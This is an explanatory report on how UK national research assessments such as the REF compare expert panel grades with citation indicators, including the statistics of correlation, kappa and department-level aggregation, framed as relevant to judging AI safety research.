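# Peer judgment versus citation indicators in national research assessment, and what the comparison means for judging AI safety research

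## How do national exercises score research, and what is being compared?

In a national research assessment, public bodies grade the research that a country's universities have produced over several years. Some countries have panels of academics read and score the work. Others rely on citation indicators, which are statistics based on how often later publications cite a piece of research. A few countries do both. Because the exercises cover many thousands of articles and influence where large sums of money go, researchers have used them for some of the largest comparisons of expert judgement with citation data. These comparisons also matter to others who fund research, since they have to decide which of it is good with no definitive answers to check their judgements against. This is especially hard in AI safety, where much of the work aims to prevent harms that nobody may ever observe.

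### Why governments grade research

The University Grants Committee, which then distributed public money among universities, ran Britain's first national exercise in 1986. According to Traag and Waltman's *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2019), the main aim was to allocate funds more transparently at a time of budget cuts. The committee rated each university's work in each subject on a four-class scale, from outstanding to below average. Later rounds, known from 1992 as the Research Assessment Exercise, refined the grades, and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced them in 2014. The second REF took place in 2021, and the next is due in 2029.

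Traag and Waltman list three official objectives for REF 2021: to account for public spending on research, to give universities and the public a benchmark of reputation, and to decide who gets funding. Each objective requires a different number from the same grades. Accountability requires only a national figure, such as the REF 2014 website's statement that 30% of the submitted research was world-leading. Reputation depends on the share of a department's work in the top grades, which newspapers turn into league tables. Funding depends on the number of highly graded pieces, so a large department receives more than a small one of equal quality. Totals like this are called "size-dependent", while shares and averages are "size-independent". The current list of purposes for REF 2029 keeps funding and accountability but replaces benchmarking with insight into the health of university research.

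### One article's way through the REF

Suppose public health researchers at a British university published an article on sepsis in newborns in 2024. In REF terms, the article is an output, a single piece of research that a university can submit. Outputs can also be books, software, datasets, works of art or reports for policymakers, though in the sciences most are journal articles.

Each university chooses which research outputs to enter, within limits. Under the submission rules of REF 2029 (2025), the number of outputs in a submission is 2.5 times the "volume measure", roughly the number of full-time-equivalent research staff, so 40 full-time posts mean 100 outputs. The work must have appeared between January 2021 and December 2028, and somebody who made a significant contribution to it must have held a suitable job at the university. The REF team expects no more than five outputs in a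 submission to depend on any one person. Universities pick what they think is their strongest work, so the panels do not grade a random sample of British research.

The university also chooses which subject area to submit the article to. The REF sorts research into 34 subject areas, called units of assessment, each with its own sub-panel. REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* groups these under four main panels: A for medicine, health and life sciences; B for physical sciences, engineering and mathematics; C for social sciences; and D for arts and humanities. The sepsis article could go to public health or clinical medicine. If its subject fits both, the university can submit it to both. Each sub-panel then assesses it separately, and the rules explicitly allow the two scores to differ. A university's submission to one unit usually corresponds to a department and is commonly called a "department".

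Two or more members of the sub-panel then read the article and settle on a score. They judge it by three criteria. Originality, as the REF 2021 panels understood it, is how far the work makes an important and innovative contribution to knowledge. Significance is the influence the work has had, or has the capacity to have, on scholarship, policy or practice. Rigour covers the coherence of the argument and the soundness of the methods. The score is a star rating:

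| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4* | world-leading |
| 3* | internationally excellent |
| 2* | internationally recognised |
| 1* | nationally recognised |

Work below the lowest of these standards is "unclassified". There is no quota for 4* work, and REF 2021's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* describes "world-leading" as an absolute standard of quality within each unit of assessment. Because the standard applies within each unit, the definition doesn't guarantee that physicists and historians judge work equally strictly, which matters for any comparison across subjects.

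The REF team then publishes a quality profile for each department, showing the percentage of its work at each star level, but does not publish the scores of individual outputs. If 30% of the department's 100 outputs earned 4*, 50% earned 3* and 20% earned 2*, an outsider can see those percentages but can't find out which score the sepsis article received. Analysts often reduce the profile to a grade point average, here 0.30 × 4 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.1. Because individual scores are confidential, most outside studies of the REF can only compare departments, and comparing individual articles requires special access.

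The overall result combines a department's outputs, the effects of its research on society, and the conditions in which its researchers work. The weight on outputs fell from 65% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. The University of Aberdeen's *Contribution to Knowledge and understanding* gives both the 2021 figure and the 55% planned for 2029.

### What a star is worth, and what the grading costs

In 2017-18 the Higher Education Funding Council for England paid universities £685 million, about 40% of its research budget, on the basis of their graded outputs. Traag and Waltman calculate that this averaged about £10,000 a year for each 4* output and £2,000 for each 3* output. The actual formula also allowed for staff numbers, the higher cost of laboratory subjects and location in London. At the average rates, the department with thirty 4* and fifty 3* outputs would earn £400,000 a year. If the panel moved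 the sepsis article from 3* to 4*, the department would gain £8,000 a year, or £56,000 over the seven years between the first two exercises. A one-star disagreement between a panel and an indicator can therefore affect funding, most of all at the boundary between 3* and 4*.

The sums are larger with the other elements and the rest of the UK included. The REF's own team says the results now inform around £2 billion of public research funding a year (REF 2029, 2026).

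The consultancy Technopolis, in the official cost evaluation of 2023, estimated that REF 2021 cost about £471 million, compared with £246 million for REF 2014. Most of the cost fell on universities, whose staff spent years choosing outputs and preparing submissions. Spread over seven years, the total comes to about £67 million a year, or between 3% and 4% of the £2 billion in annual funding that depends on the results. Whether that is too much is debatable, but cost is the main reason for wanting to use indicators instead. Citation databases already exist, and a small team could use them to compute scores for every department in the country at a tiny fraction of the cost. Universities would still spend some money deciding what to submit, unless the exercise counted everything they published.

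Besides cost and agreement, Traag and Waltman note two objections to metrics from the *Metric Tide*, the official report on metrics that followed REF 2014. Many academics distrust metrics but accept peer review, and a formula that ties funding to citations may tempt people to chase citations. Both objections would apply even if indicators matched the panels perfectly.

### What the citation indicators measure

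Raw citation counts are a poor way to compare articles from different fields or years. Biomedical authors cite far more than mathematicians do, and an article from 2015 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2020. Field-normalised citations correct for both differences by dividing an article's count by the average for its field and year. An article with 12 citations scores 1.2 if that average is 10, while a mathematics article with 6 citations scores 2.0 if its average is 3.

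Analysts usually score a department by averaging these values or counting its highly cited articles. For example, a department might have five articles, all from one field and one year. The field average is 10 citations, and an article needs 25 to be among the 10% most cited.

| Article | Citations | Field-normalised citations | Among the 10% most cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0 | no |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | no |
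| C | 8 | 0.8 | no |
| D | 12 | 1.2 | no |
| E | 76 | 7.6 | yes |

The average is 2.0, twice the norm for the field, and article E alone accounts for about three quarters of it. Without E the department would score 0.6. A few articles usually receive a large part of all citations. The top-10% share, the proportion of a department's outputs among the 10% most cited in their field and year, is less sensitive to a single highly cited article. Here it is 20% (one article in five), against 10% for the field. If article E had received 30 citations instead of 76, the average would fall to about 1.1, but the top-10% share would stay at 20%. However, the share ignores every difference below the threshold, so articles A and D count the same.

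A third kind of measure scores the journal instead of the article. The best-known is the impact factor, the average number of citations in one year to what the journal published in the two years before. It is a crude measure of an article's quality because, as the table illustrates, a few much-cited articles raise the journal's average and most of the others fall below it. But it is available as soon as an article is published, when there are no citations to count. Some outputs submitted to REF 2029 will be that new, because the submission deadline is in November 2028 and outputs are eligible if they appear by the end of December.

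Panels and indicators therefore measure different things. Citations reflect how much other authors have used an article so far. That is relevant to significance, though the REF's criterion also includes influence on policy and practice, and future influence. It is less relevant to originality and hardly relevant to rigour, since authors also cite work to attack it. Citation databases also cover journal articles well but books, software and artworks badly. If the two methods nevertheless give similar results, both may be responding to the quality of the work, or both may be responding to something else, such as the fame of the journal or the university.

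### How to measure agreement

Most studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. For a set of departments with panel scores x and indicator scores y, the usual version is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means a sum over all the departments. Departments that are above average on both measures, or below average on both, push r up, and departments that are high on one and low on the other pull it down. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that no straight-line relation exists. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line through the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half. Because a few huge citation counts can dominate the sum, some researchers put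 ranks in place of the scores themselves and report a rank correlation.

Two methods can be highly correlated and still give different answers. Suppose panels rate 10%, 20% and 30% of the outputs of three equal-sized departments as 4*, while an indicator puts the shares of excellent work at 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if funding were proportional to the number of excellent outputs, the weakest department would get 17% of the money under the panels' ratings and 22% under the indicator. Traag and Waltman find correlations hard to interpret, so they measure the size of the differences between the two results instead. They also found that earlier researchers, who had no common standard for judging correlations, disagreed about values of about 0.7, which some considered too low to justify using metrics and others considered high enough.

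Kappa is a measure for a different situation, in which two raters sort the same items into categories. It corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Suppose two raters each call half of 200 papers excellent and agree on 130 of them, or 65%. Two people who flipped coins would both say "excellent" a quarter of the time and both say "not excellent" another quarter, and so would agree on 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

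kappa = (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one grade is very common. If both raters call 90% of the papers excellent, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. With several grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 3* and 4* as less serious than one between 1* and 4*. The weights affect the result, so weighted and unweighted kappas are not directly comparable.

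### Three national models

The UK relies on panels that read the research, and some panels also consult citation data. In Italy's VQR, run by the agency ANVUR, reviewers have scored some outputs, while citation and journal indicators have helped to score others. Australia's ERA, which ran from 2010 to 2018, used citation analysis in most of the sciences and peer review in most of the humanities and social sciences.

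In the UK's REF 2021, the sub-panels that asked for citation counts could use them only to supplement their reading, and no sub-panel could use journal impact factors. The rules for the next round are in REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods*, which the REF team published in final form on 11 November 2026. For the first time, the four main panels have agreed on shared criteria and quality definitions, but they still differ over citations. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, a summary for the firm Research Consulting, reports that Main Panels A and B will use citation data, though in different ways, while only one sub-panel in Main Panel C (the social sciences) and none in Main Panel D (the arts and humanities) will do so.

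## Do citation counts match panel scores for single papers?

In 2014 David Willetts, then the universities minister, commissioned an independent review of research metrics. For the review, analysts at the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which managed the REF and still held the confidential scores of single papers, matched those scores to citation data. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the review's conclusions, and HEFCE's supplement of the same name (2015) contains the statistics.

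### Matching scores to citations

The REF 2014 panels graded 191,150 outputs. HEFCE could use only 149,670 of them (78%), mainly because many of the others had no digital object identifier (DOI), the code that databases use to recognise a publication. The publisher Elsevier supplied data on 15 indicators, including citation statistics, two journal indicators, and counts of authors, tweets and downloads. HEFCE then calculated the rank correlation between each numerical indicator and the panels' star ratings.

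DOI coverage varied widely by subject. More than 90% of outputs had a DOI in every unit of assessment in medicine, the natural sciences and engineering, compared with 41% in law, 37% in history and 17% in classics. Only a quarter of the classics outputs were journal articles, and a third of those articles had no DOI. HEFCE found that the missing outputs had a different chance of scoring 4* from the others, even in subjects with good coverage, so an analyst cannot assume that the two groups are alike.

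Across all subjects and years, the star ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with raw citation counts and 0.28 with field-normalised citations. The correlations were slightly higher for the two journal indicators, at 0.33 and 0.34, and much lower for tweets, at 0.09.

Journal indicators match panel scores better than citation counts do largely because of recent papers. The correlation for citation counts was 0.38 for papers from 2008, 0.25 for 2012 and 0.15 for 2013, the last of which had had little time to collect citations. The correlation for one journal indicator, source-normalised impact per paper (SNIP), fell much less, from 0.35 for 2008 to 0.31 for 2012. Almost no papers from 2013 had a SNIP value, which also makes its overall correlation look better. An article's own citations were therefore a better guide to its panel score than its journal was for old papers, but a worse one for new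 papers. This is awkward for the REF, which has to grade a lot of new work and forbids its panels to use journal impact factors.

The differences between subjects were larger still. For papers from 2008, the correlation between citation counts and panel scores was 0.68 in clinical medicine and about 0.6 in physics, chemistry and biology, but only 0.29 in mathematics and 0.11 in law. A few humanities subjects had negative correlations, based on very few papers (15 in classics). In economics, citation counts had a correlation of 0.33 with panel scores, but the other journal indicator, the SCImago Journal Rank, had a correlation of 0.75, the highest in the analysis. Perhaps the economics panel relied on the journal's name, or perhaps economics journals select papers by the same standards as the panel, but these data can't show which explanation is right.

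Panel scores are also not fully independent of citations. Eleven of the 36 sub-panels could see citation counts when they graded, mostly in the life and physical sciences, where the correlations were highest. Panel members told the review that the counts mattered only in borderline cases. But Wilsdon and colleagues also point out that the people who cite papers and the people who review them belong to the same communities, and that reviewers may already know a paper's citation count.

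### What a citation threshold would have selected

HEFCE also tested how well a citation threshold would identify the 4* papers. For the 21,060 outputs from 2008, it classed a paper as 4* if it had at least 41 citations. It chose 41 because about as many papers reach that threshold as the panels rated 4*.

| | Panel gave 4* | Panel gave less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 or more citations | 2,495 | 2,435 | 4,930 |
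| 40 or fewer | 2,545 | 13,585 | 16,130 |
| Total | 5,040 | 16,020 | 21,060 |

Precision is the share of the selected papers that the panels rated 4*, the top score. Here it is 2,495 out of 4,930, or 50.6%. Sensitivity is the share of the panels' 4* papers that the rule selected. Here it is 2,495 out of 5,040, or 49.5%.

That is still much better than chance. The panels gave 4* to 24% of all these papers, so a random selection would have had a precision of 24%. The rule and the panels put 76% of the papers on the same side of the 4* line. With these proportions, they would have agreed on 64% by chance, so kappa is about 0.35.

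A stricter citation threshold wrongly selects fewer papers but misses more of those the panels scored highly. When HEFCE selected only papers among the 1% most cited in the world, precision rose to 70.7% but sensitivity fell to 25.7%. A looser threshold can look more impressive than it is. Of the papers with at least seven citations, 81.5% earned 3* or 4*, but so did 75.6% of all the papers.

The results for single subjects vary widely, partly because 41 citations are common in some fields and rare in others:

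| Unit of assessment | Outputs from 2008 | Correlation with citation count | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 2,070 | 0.68 | 49% | 93% |
| Physics | 1,225 | 0.61 | 51% | 87% |
| Computer science | 1,035 | 0.48 | 70% | 33% |
| Economics | 275 | 0.33 | 79% | 17% |
| Mathematics | 830 | 0.29 | 49% | 21% |
| Law | 240 | 0.11 | 25% | 2% |

In clinical medicine the rule finds nearly every 4* paper, but it also selects as many papers that the panel rated lower. In mathematics it misses four out of five 4* papers. Field-normalising the citations makes the results more alike across subjects but no better overall, with precision of 49.6% and sensitivity of 48.6%. HEFCE's summary puts the best case at one wrong selection in four, but its annex includes a somewhat better one. In biology, the panel gave 4* to 83% of the papers in the top 1%, though the rule still missed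 nearly two thirds of the panel's 4* papers.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one paper

Suppose that citations and panel scores in some field both follow a bell curve and have a correlation r. If someone draws two papers at random, the probability that the more cited one also has the higher score is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the correlation between citation counts and panel scores is r = 0.3, the more-cited of two papers has about a 60% chance of having the higher score, compared with 50% by chance. A paper with more citations than 84% of its field has a 62% chance of an above-average score. Knowing a paper's citation count narrows the spread of its likely scores by only 5%, to √(1 − r²) = 95% of the spread for all papers.

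A funder who knows nothing else about two papers should therefore lean slightly towards the more cited one. But the correlation doesn't justify calling a rarely cited paper weak, and it doesn't show which measure is wrong when the two disagree. Panels also make errors, which limits how high any correlation with their scores can be. Even with a correlation of 0.3 for single papers, the two measures could agree much more closely on whole departments.

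HEFCE found one such disagreement when it compared male and female authors. In the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, women's papers were less likely to receive a 4* than men's papers with the same indicator values. Either the panels marked women's papers down or the indicators overstated their quality. The second explanation is less plausible if authors tend to under-cite women, but the analysis can't rule it out.

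The REF figures probably also understate how well citations would match panel scores for research in general. Universities submit what they believe is their best work, and a correlation usually shrinks when the weak cases are missing. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of monthly citations for papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and found correlations of only 0.16 at ICLR and 0.09 at NeurIPS. These figures are probably understated too, because the conferences had already rejected most of the papers their reviewers disliked.

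### From the statistics to a recommendation

Wilsdon and colleagues concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant" expert judgement. They recommended that panels keep using citation data as background, but rejected a REF based on metrics alone as not "sufficiently robust, defensible or desirable". They rejected it for several reasons, which need different evidence.

The statistical argument is that indicators give different results from the panels and hardly cover some subjects. HEFCE's figures support this for single papers, but they are calculated as if the panels' grades were correct, and the review lists many weaknesses of peer review, including inconsistency and a bias towards prestigious institutions. The precision and sensitivity figures also cover only one indicator at a time, so they don't show how well a combination would match the grades.

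The review is also ambiguous about whether its conclusion is permanent. It describes assessment by indicators alone as "not currently feasible", which suggests that better data could change the answer, but it adds that no set of numbers is likely to capture the panels' judgements. *Can metrics be used responsibly* (2015), a critical post on the blog The Disorder of Things, emphasised the second claim because its authors had already argued that citations were unlikely to capture originality or rigour. The correlations can't establish a claim that general, because they show only that the indicators available in 2014 did not reproduce the grades.

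The review warns that if citations brought in money, researchers might, for example, form "citation clubs" to cite one another or divide one study into several papers. HEFCE measured its correlations when citation counts had little direct effect on REF grades, so even a correlation of 0.9 would not have guaranteed the same agreement once funding depended on citations. Wilsdon and colleagues also worried that a fixed formula would preserve an old definition of excellence while research moved on. The incentive argument is a forecast about behaviour, and the review has much less data for it than for the statistical argument.

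Whether academics accept the method also matters to the decision, because an assessment they regard as illegitimate may be hard to run. Most of those who submitted evidence were sceptical about giving metrics a larger role, and many called peer review the gold standard. Their opinion is poor evidence about which method is more accurate, particularly as they chose to take part and have a stake in the result.

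The review also doubted that metrics would save much money, because universities had put considerable effort into checking and correcting the citation data for REF 2014, even though the data played only a small part in the assessment.

### A second look, with the scores from REF 2021

Mike Thelwall, a member of the review's steering group, later led another large study of the same question. In March 2022 his team at the University of Wolverhampton received the provisional REF 2021 scores of 148,977 journal articles, nearly all those submitted by universities other than Wolverhampton. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) limited its main analysis to articles from 2014 to 2018, so that each had had at least two years to collect citations. It also removed duplicates within each unit. HEFCE had counted an article again whenever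 another author submitted it, which gave extra weight to papers with many authors, and these tend to be better and more cited. This left 87,739 articles.

The team also changed the way it normalised citations. For an article with c citations, the score was

ln(1 + c) / average of ln(1 + c) for its field and year

The logarithm reduces the influence of extreme counts. An article with 76 citations has more than six times as many as one with 12, but its score is only 1.7 times as high.

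The correlation between this score and the star rating was positive in all 34 units of assessment. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 and was highest in chemistry and generally lowest in the arts and humanities, with mathematics at 0.35. The negative correlations that HEFCE had found in some humanities subjects probably arose by chance because the samples were small. Even in the new data, the results for classics (70 articles) and theology (124) are compatible with no correlation. In chemistry, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the more cited of two papers would have the higher panel score about 69% of the time.

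The correlations also depend on how one defines a field. When Thelwall and colleagues sorted articles by the subject categories of two citation databases instead of the REF's units, the correlation for chemistry fell from 0.57 to about 0.4. The correlations were much the same for articles that had had at least five years to collect citations. That doesn't fit easily with HEFCE's data, where correlations were already lower for papers from 2011 than for papers from 2008.

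The team then looked for a level of citations that guaranteed a 4* and found none. No unit had all of its 25 most cited articles graded 4*, although seven units came close. This test is very demanding, because even if 90% of a field's most cited papers deserved a 4*, a group of 25 would contain at least one exception 93% of the time. A more telling result is that in most units an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to score below 4*. The average grade rose with citations, but ever more slowly, so ten extra citations went with a larger rise in grade for a little-cited article than for a highly cited one.

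Journal citation rates matched article grades about as well as the articles' own citations did. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Levitt, 2022), a companion study, reports correlations of 0.11 to 0.43 between a journal's average citation rate and its articles' grades across 27 broad fields. Under the same field classification, the correlations for the articles' own citations ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

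Nobody can rerun these analyses, because the REF team had to delete the individual scores in 2022 for legal reasons. Later studies, such as *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), mostly have to use the average grade of an article's department in place of the article's own grade.

The UK funding bodies also commissioned a follow-up to the 2015 review. *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon, December 2022) again advised against an all-metric REF. It was not independent of the first review, which Wilsdon had chaired and Curry had served on. According to Times Higher Education's *Avoid all metric approach REF says review*, the three accepted that better analytical tools might create more opportunities to use metrics, but thought it "unlikely" that an assessment led by citation data would give researchers and government what they need. They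 were more open to changing the scale of the exercise, and suggested in Research Professional News' *The authors of a report on research assessment reflect on changes* that the REF might one day assess main panels or whole universities instead of departments, because aggregated data may be a more reliable guide to quality.

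## Why does agreement rise when papers are added up by department?

Researchers have compared citations with peer review in nearly every British research assessment since 1986. Most of these studies found correlations of about 0.7, and a few found about 0.9, for example in psychology, according to a review by Traag and Waltman. HEFCE's correlations for REF 2014 were lower, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, mainly because HEFCE compared single papers, while the earlier researchers compared departments.

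Combining papers by department can raise the correlation between peer judgment and citation indicators in two ways. Averaging over many papers removes much of the luck in each paper's score, so differences between departments are clearer. Adding the scores into totals makes large departments score higher than small ones on both measures, even if the measures disagree completely about quality.

### What averaging does

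Suppose that the panel score and the citation score of a paper each have two parts. One part is the same for all the papers of a department and the same in both measures. The other part varies from paper to paper. For paper j of department i:

panel score = Dᵢ + eᵢⱼ

citation score = Dᵢ + fᵢⱼ

The department part D has variance t. The paper parts e and f each have variance w, and their covariance is c, which is positive if the better papers within a department also tend to get more citations. When someone averages n papers, D stays as it was, but the variance of the paper parts shrinks to w/n and their covariance to c/n. The correlation between the two averages is therefore

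r = (t + c/n) / (t + w/n)

With t = 0.1, w = 0.9 and c = 0.2, differences between departments account for only a tenth of the variation between papers. The correlation for single papers is 0.30, about what HEFCE found. For averages of 50 papers, it is 0.104/0.118, or 0.88. The same data can therefore produce a low correlation for papers and a high one for departments.

The first column below uses these values. The second sets c = 0, so that citations give no information about which of a department's papers are better. The third returns to c = 0.2 but adds a separate department-level error, with variance 0.05, to each measure.

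| Papers averaged | Basic case | No agreement within departments | Separate department-level errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The second column shows that a high correlation for departments implies little about the correlation for papers. An indicator can rank departments almost perfectly and still be useless for choosing between two papers from the same department.

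The third column shows that averaging does not remove every kind of error. A panel might undervalue the kind of research one department specialises in, or a citation database might miss the conferences where another publishes. Such an error affects all of the department's papers in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't reduce it. If these errors have a variance of 0.05 in each measure, the correlation cannot exceed 0.1/0.15, or 0.67.

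An error that both measures share raises the correlation. If reviewers and citing authors both favour famous universities, fame becomes part of D, and the correlation rises just as it would if D were all quality. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, mention that reviewers may have this bias. If departments don't differ (t = 0), the formula keeps the correlation at c/w, here 0.22, however many papers one averages, because averaging removes the information about single papers as fast as it removes the noise.

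### What multiplying by size does

The second effect can occur without any agreement about quality. *Big Macs and Eigenfactor Scores* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2009) illustrates it with hamburgers. Across 22 countries, the price of a Big Mac and the average hourly wage, both in local currency, have a correlation of 0.99, even though the average worker had to work seven minutes to buy one in Denmark and nearly two hours in China. The correlation is high because a Hungarian forint is worth far less than a British pound, which makes both numbers large in Hungary and small in Britain. Karl Pearson coined the term "spurious correlation" for a version of this problem in 1897. Udny Yule later pointed out that even when two death rates are unrelated, the numbers of deaths are correlated because both rates are multiplied by the same populations.

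In research assessment, department size takes the place of the currency. Suppose that two quality scores are unrelated to each other and to size. Let k be the variance of department size divided by the square of its mean, and let v be the same ratio for each quality score. The correlation between the two totals is then

r = k / (k + v + kv)

If the standard deviation of size equals its mean (k = 1), and that of each quality score is 30% of its mean (v = 0.09), the totals have a correlation of 0.85. A simple count of papers, which ignores quality, would correlate even more strongly with either total (0.92), because it adds no noise of its own. A correlation of 0.9 between totals is therefore weak evidence that citations track quality.

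The effect is easy to see in Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of a citation-based indicator and peer review*, who studied the 2008 exercise. They compared the panels' grades for outputs with field-normalised citations, first per head and then multiplied by the number of researchers:

| Discipline | Departments | Correlation per head | Correlation of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
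| Chemistry | 29 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Geography and environment | 41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 39 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Physics | 41 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mechanical engineering | 30 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| History | 79 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Mryglod and colleagues concluded that citations should not be used for ranking, but might help to set funding for large departments in the natural sciences. They defended multiplying by department size, arguing that small departments have noisier scores and otherwise get too much weight. The concern is fair, but they could address it by giving large departments more weight in a correlation of the averages, which would not put size into both measures. Funding does depend on size, but funders already know how many staff each department has, so they need citations only for the part of funding that doesn't depend on staff numbers.

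Their data also allow a rough check of the averaging argument. If it is right, agreement should be closer among large departments. In chemistry, the per-head correlation was 0.82 for the 12 large departments and 0.34 for the other 17, and biology showed a smaller difference in the same direction. But in sociology and geography, agreement was weaker among the large departments than among the others, and in history the correlation for large departments was negative. These groups are small, and large departments may resemble one another more, which would lower t.

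In *Running the REF on a rainy Sunday afternoon*, Harzing (2017) found a correlation of 0.97 between the total citations of 118 universities and their "power ratings" in REF 2014, which are quality scores weighted by staff numbers. On average, a university's rank on the two lists differed by 6.8 places. But both measures grow with the size of the university, so a high correlation was likely from the start.

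Harzing's results show that two citation rankings can both have a correlation of 0.97 with the REF ranking and still place individual universities very differently. On raw citations, the London School of Economics (LSE) ranked 18 places below Liverpool, which does more work in heavily cited fields with large teams. After a correction for the number of co-authors, the LSE ranked 23 places above Liverpool. Because the two correlations were the same, they were no help in choosing between the rankings.

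### Comparing shares instead of totals

Traag and Waltman used the results of REF 2014 to try to separate the two effects. They found 133,469 of the 190,962 submitted outputs in the Web of Science, a citation database. The share was above 90% in most of the natural sciences but only 9% in classics. They counted citations up to the end of 2014, roughly what an assessor could have used at the time, and normalised them within about 4,000 narrow fields that an algorithm had identified from citation links.

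Traag and Waltman then compared each department's top-10% share with the share of its outputs that the panel had rated 4*. In physics, more than 40% of the submitted papers were among the 10% most cited in the world, since universities submit their best work, but the panel gave only 21% of them 4*. To put the two shares on the same scale, Traag and Waltman divided the total number of 4* outputs in each subject by the total number of top-10% papers. The ratio for physics was 0.49, so they would predict a 4* share of about 20% for a physics department with a top-10% share of 40%.

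They report two measures of how far such predictions were from the panels' results. The median absolute difference is the typical gap in percentage points. If the panel gave a department 30% and citations predict 33%, the gap is 3 points. The median absolute percentage difference expresses the gap as a proportion of the panel's figure, here 10%. This proportion is the same for shares and totals because department size cancels out, and it shows roughly how much money would move if funding followed the number of 4* outputs. Both measures are medians, so half of the departments have larger gaps.

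| Unit of assessment | Correlation of totals | Correlation of shares | Typical gap in points | Typical gap in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Clinical medicine | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 15 |
| Public health | 0.98 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Chemistry | 0.94 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 23 |
| Economics | 0.95 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 27 |
| Biology | 0.98 | 0.69 | 9.0 | 32 |
| Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.39 | 5.9 | 33 |
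| Computer science | 0.87 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 46 |
| Sociology | 0.86 | 0.27 | 4.8 | 26 |
| Law | 0.87 | 0.40 | 8.1 | 85 |
| Music, drama and dance | 0.55 | 0.33 | 17.8 | 98 |

Mathematics shows the size effect most clearly, with a correlation of 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for shares. In biology, the correlation for totals is 0.98, yet switching to citations would change the typical department's number of 4* outputs by nearly a third.

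Even the correlation of shares can mislead, because it depends on how much departments differ as well as on how accurate the predictions are. If most departments have similar 4* shares, a small gap is enough to change their order. Economics has the highest correlation in the table, but its typical gap is the same as in mathematics and larger than in sociology, where the correlation is only 0.27.

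Averaging also helped some subjects much more than others. For single papers from 2008, HEFCE found correlations with citation counts of 0.61 in physics, 0.33 in economics and 0.48 in computer science. For departments, Traag and Waltman's figures are 0.86, 0.89 and 0.49. The two analyses used different citation measures, so the comparison is rough, but computer science seems to have gained almost nothing from averaging. One likely reason is that the Web of Science covered only 61% of its outputs. If some departments publish more than others in places the database misses, the error affects the whole department, and averaging its papers doesn't cancel it. Coverage can't fully explain the weak correlations, because mechanical engineering had 93% coverage and its correlation of shares was still only 0.39.

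### How much would a second panel have differed?

An average physics department submitted 157 outputs, of which about 33 earned 4*. A 12% gap is four 4* outputs, or about £40,000 a year at the average rate for 2017-18. Whether that error is acceptable depends partly on how much the result would have changed if other experts had graded the outputs.

Nobody had run a second REF panel, so Traag and Waltman simulated one. They assumed that every paper has a true value, that reviewers perceive this value multiplied by a random error, and that a paper earns 4* if the perceived value is above a threshold. From each department's actual 4* share they estimated how good its papers generally were. They then drew a plausible true value for each paper, drew new errors and graded the papers again, repeating the process 1,000 times.

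The result depends on the size of the errors, which they had to guess. On a logarithmic scale, they gave true values within a department a variance of 1 and tried error variances of 0.1 and 1. Two panels' perceived values for one department's papers would then have a correlation of 1/1.1 = 0.91 with the smaller error variance and 1/2 = 0.50 with the larger. In many subjects, the simulated second panel changed a typical department's number of 4* outputs by 10% to 15%.

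By this standard, citations agree with the physics panel about as well as a second panel would have. Traag and Waltman also name clinical medicine and public health as fields where metrics might be an alternative to peer review, but the evidence there is weaker. In both fields, the typical percentage gap was larger than peer-review error alone produced in the simulation. In public health, though, the gap in percentage points was within the simulated range when the simulation assumed large reviewer errors.

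The simulation may also overstate how well two peer review panels would agree, because it gives each paper a separate error. A real second panel might judge a whole line of research differently, which would shift the scores of all of a department's papers in the same direction. Two real panels would then differ more than the simulated ones, and citations would look better by comparison. On the other hand, REF panel members discuss their scores, which may make their errors smaller than Traag and Waltman's larger guess. Traag and colleagues later used Italian data to measure the agreement between reviewers instead of assuming it.

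At some universities, the gap between the citation and panel results in physics is too large for the smaller amount of random error to explain. Citations would give Oxford 22% fewer 4* outputs than the panel did, while the simulated panels changed Oxford's number by between −14% and +9%. The panel may have been too generous to Oxford, or it may have recognised good work that had few citations. Queen Mary's gap was also 22%, but that was well within its simulated range. Citations would have more than tripled the number of 4* outputs at Aberystwyth, a far larger change than the simulation produced. A funder who looked only at the 12% for the typical department would not expect a change of that size.

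### Other department-level studies

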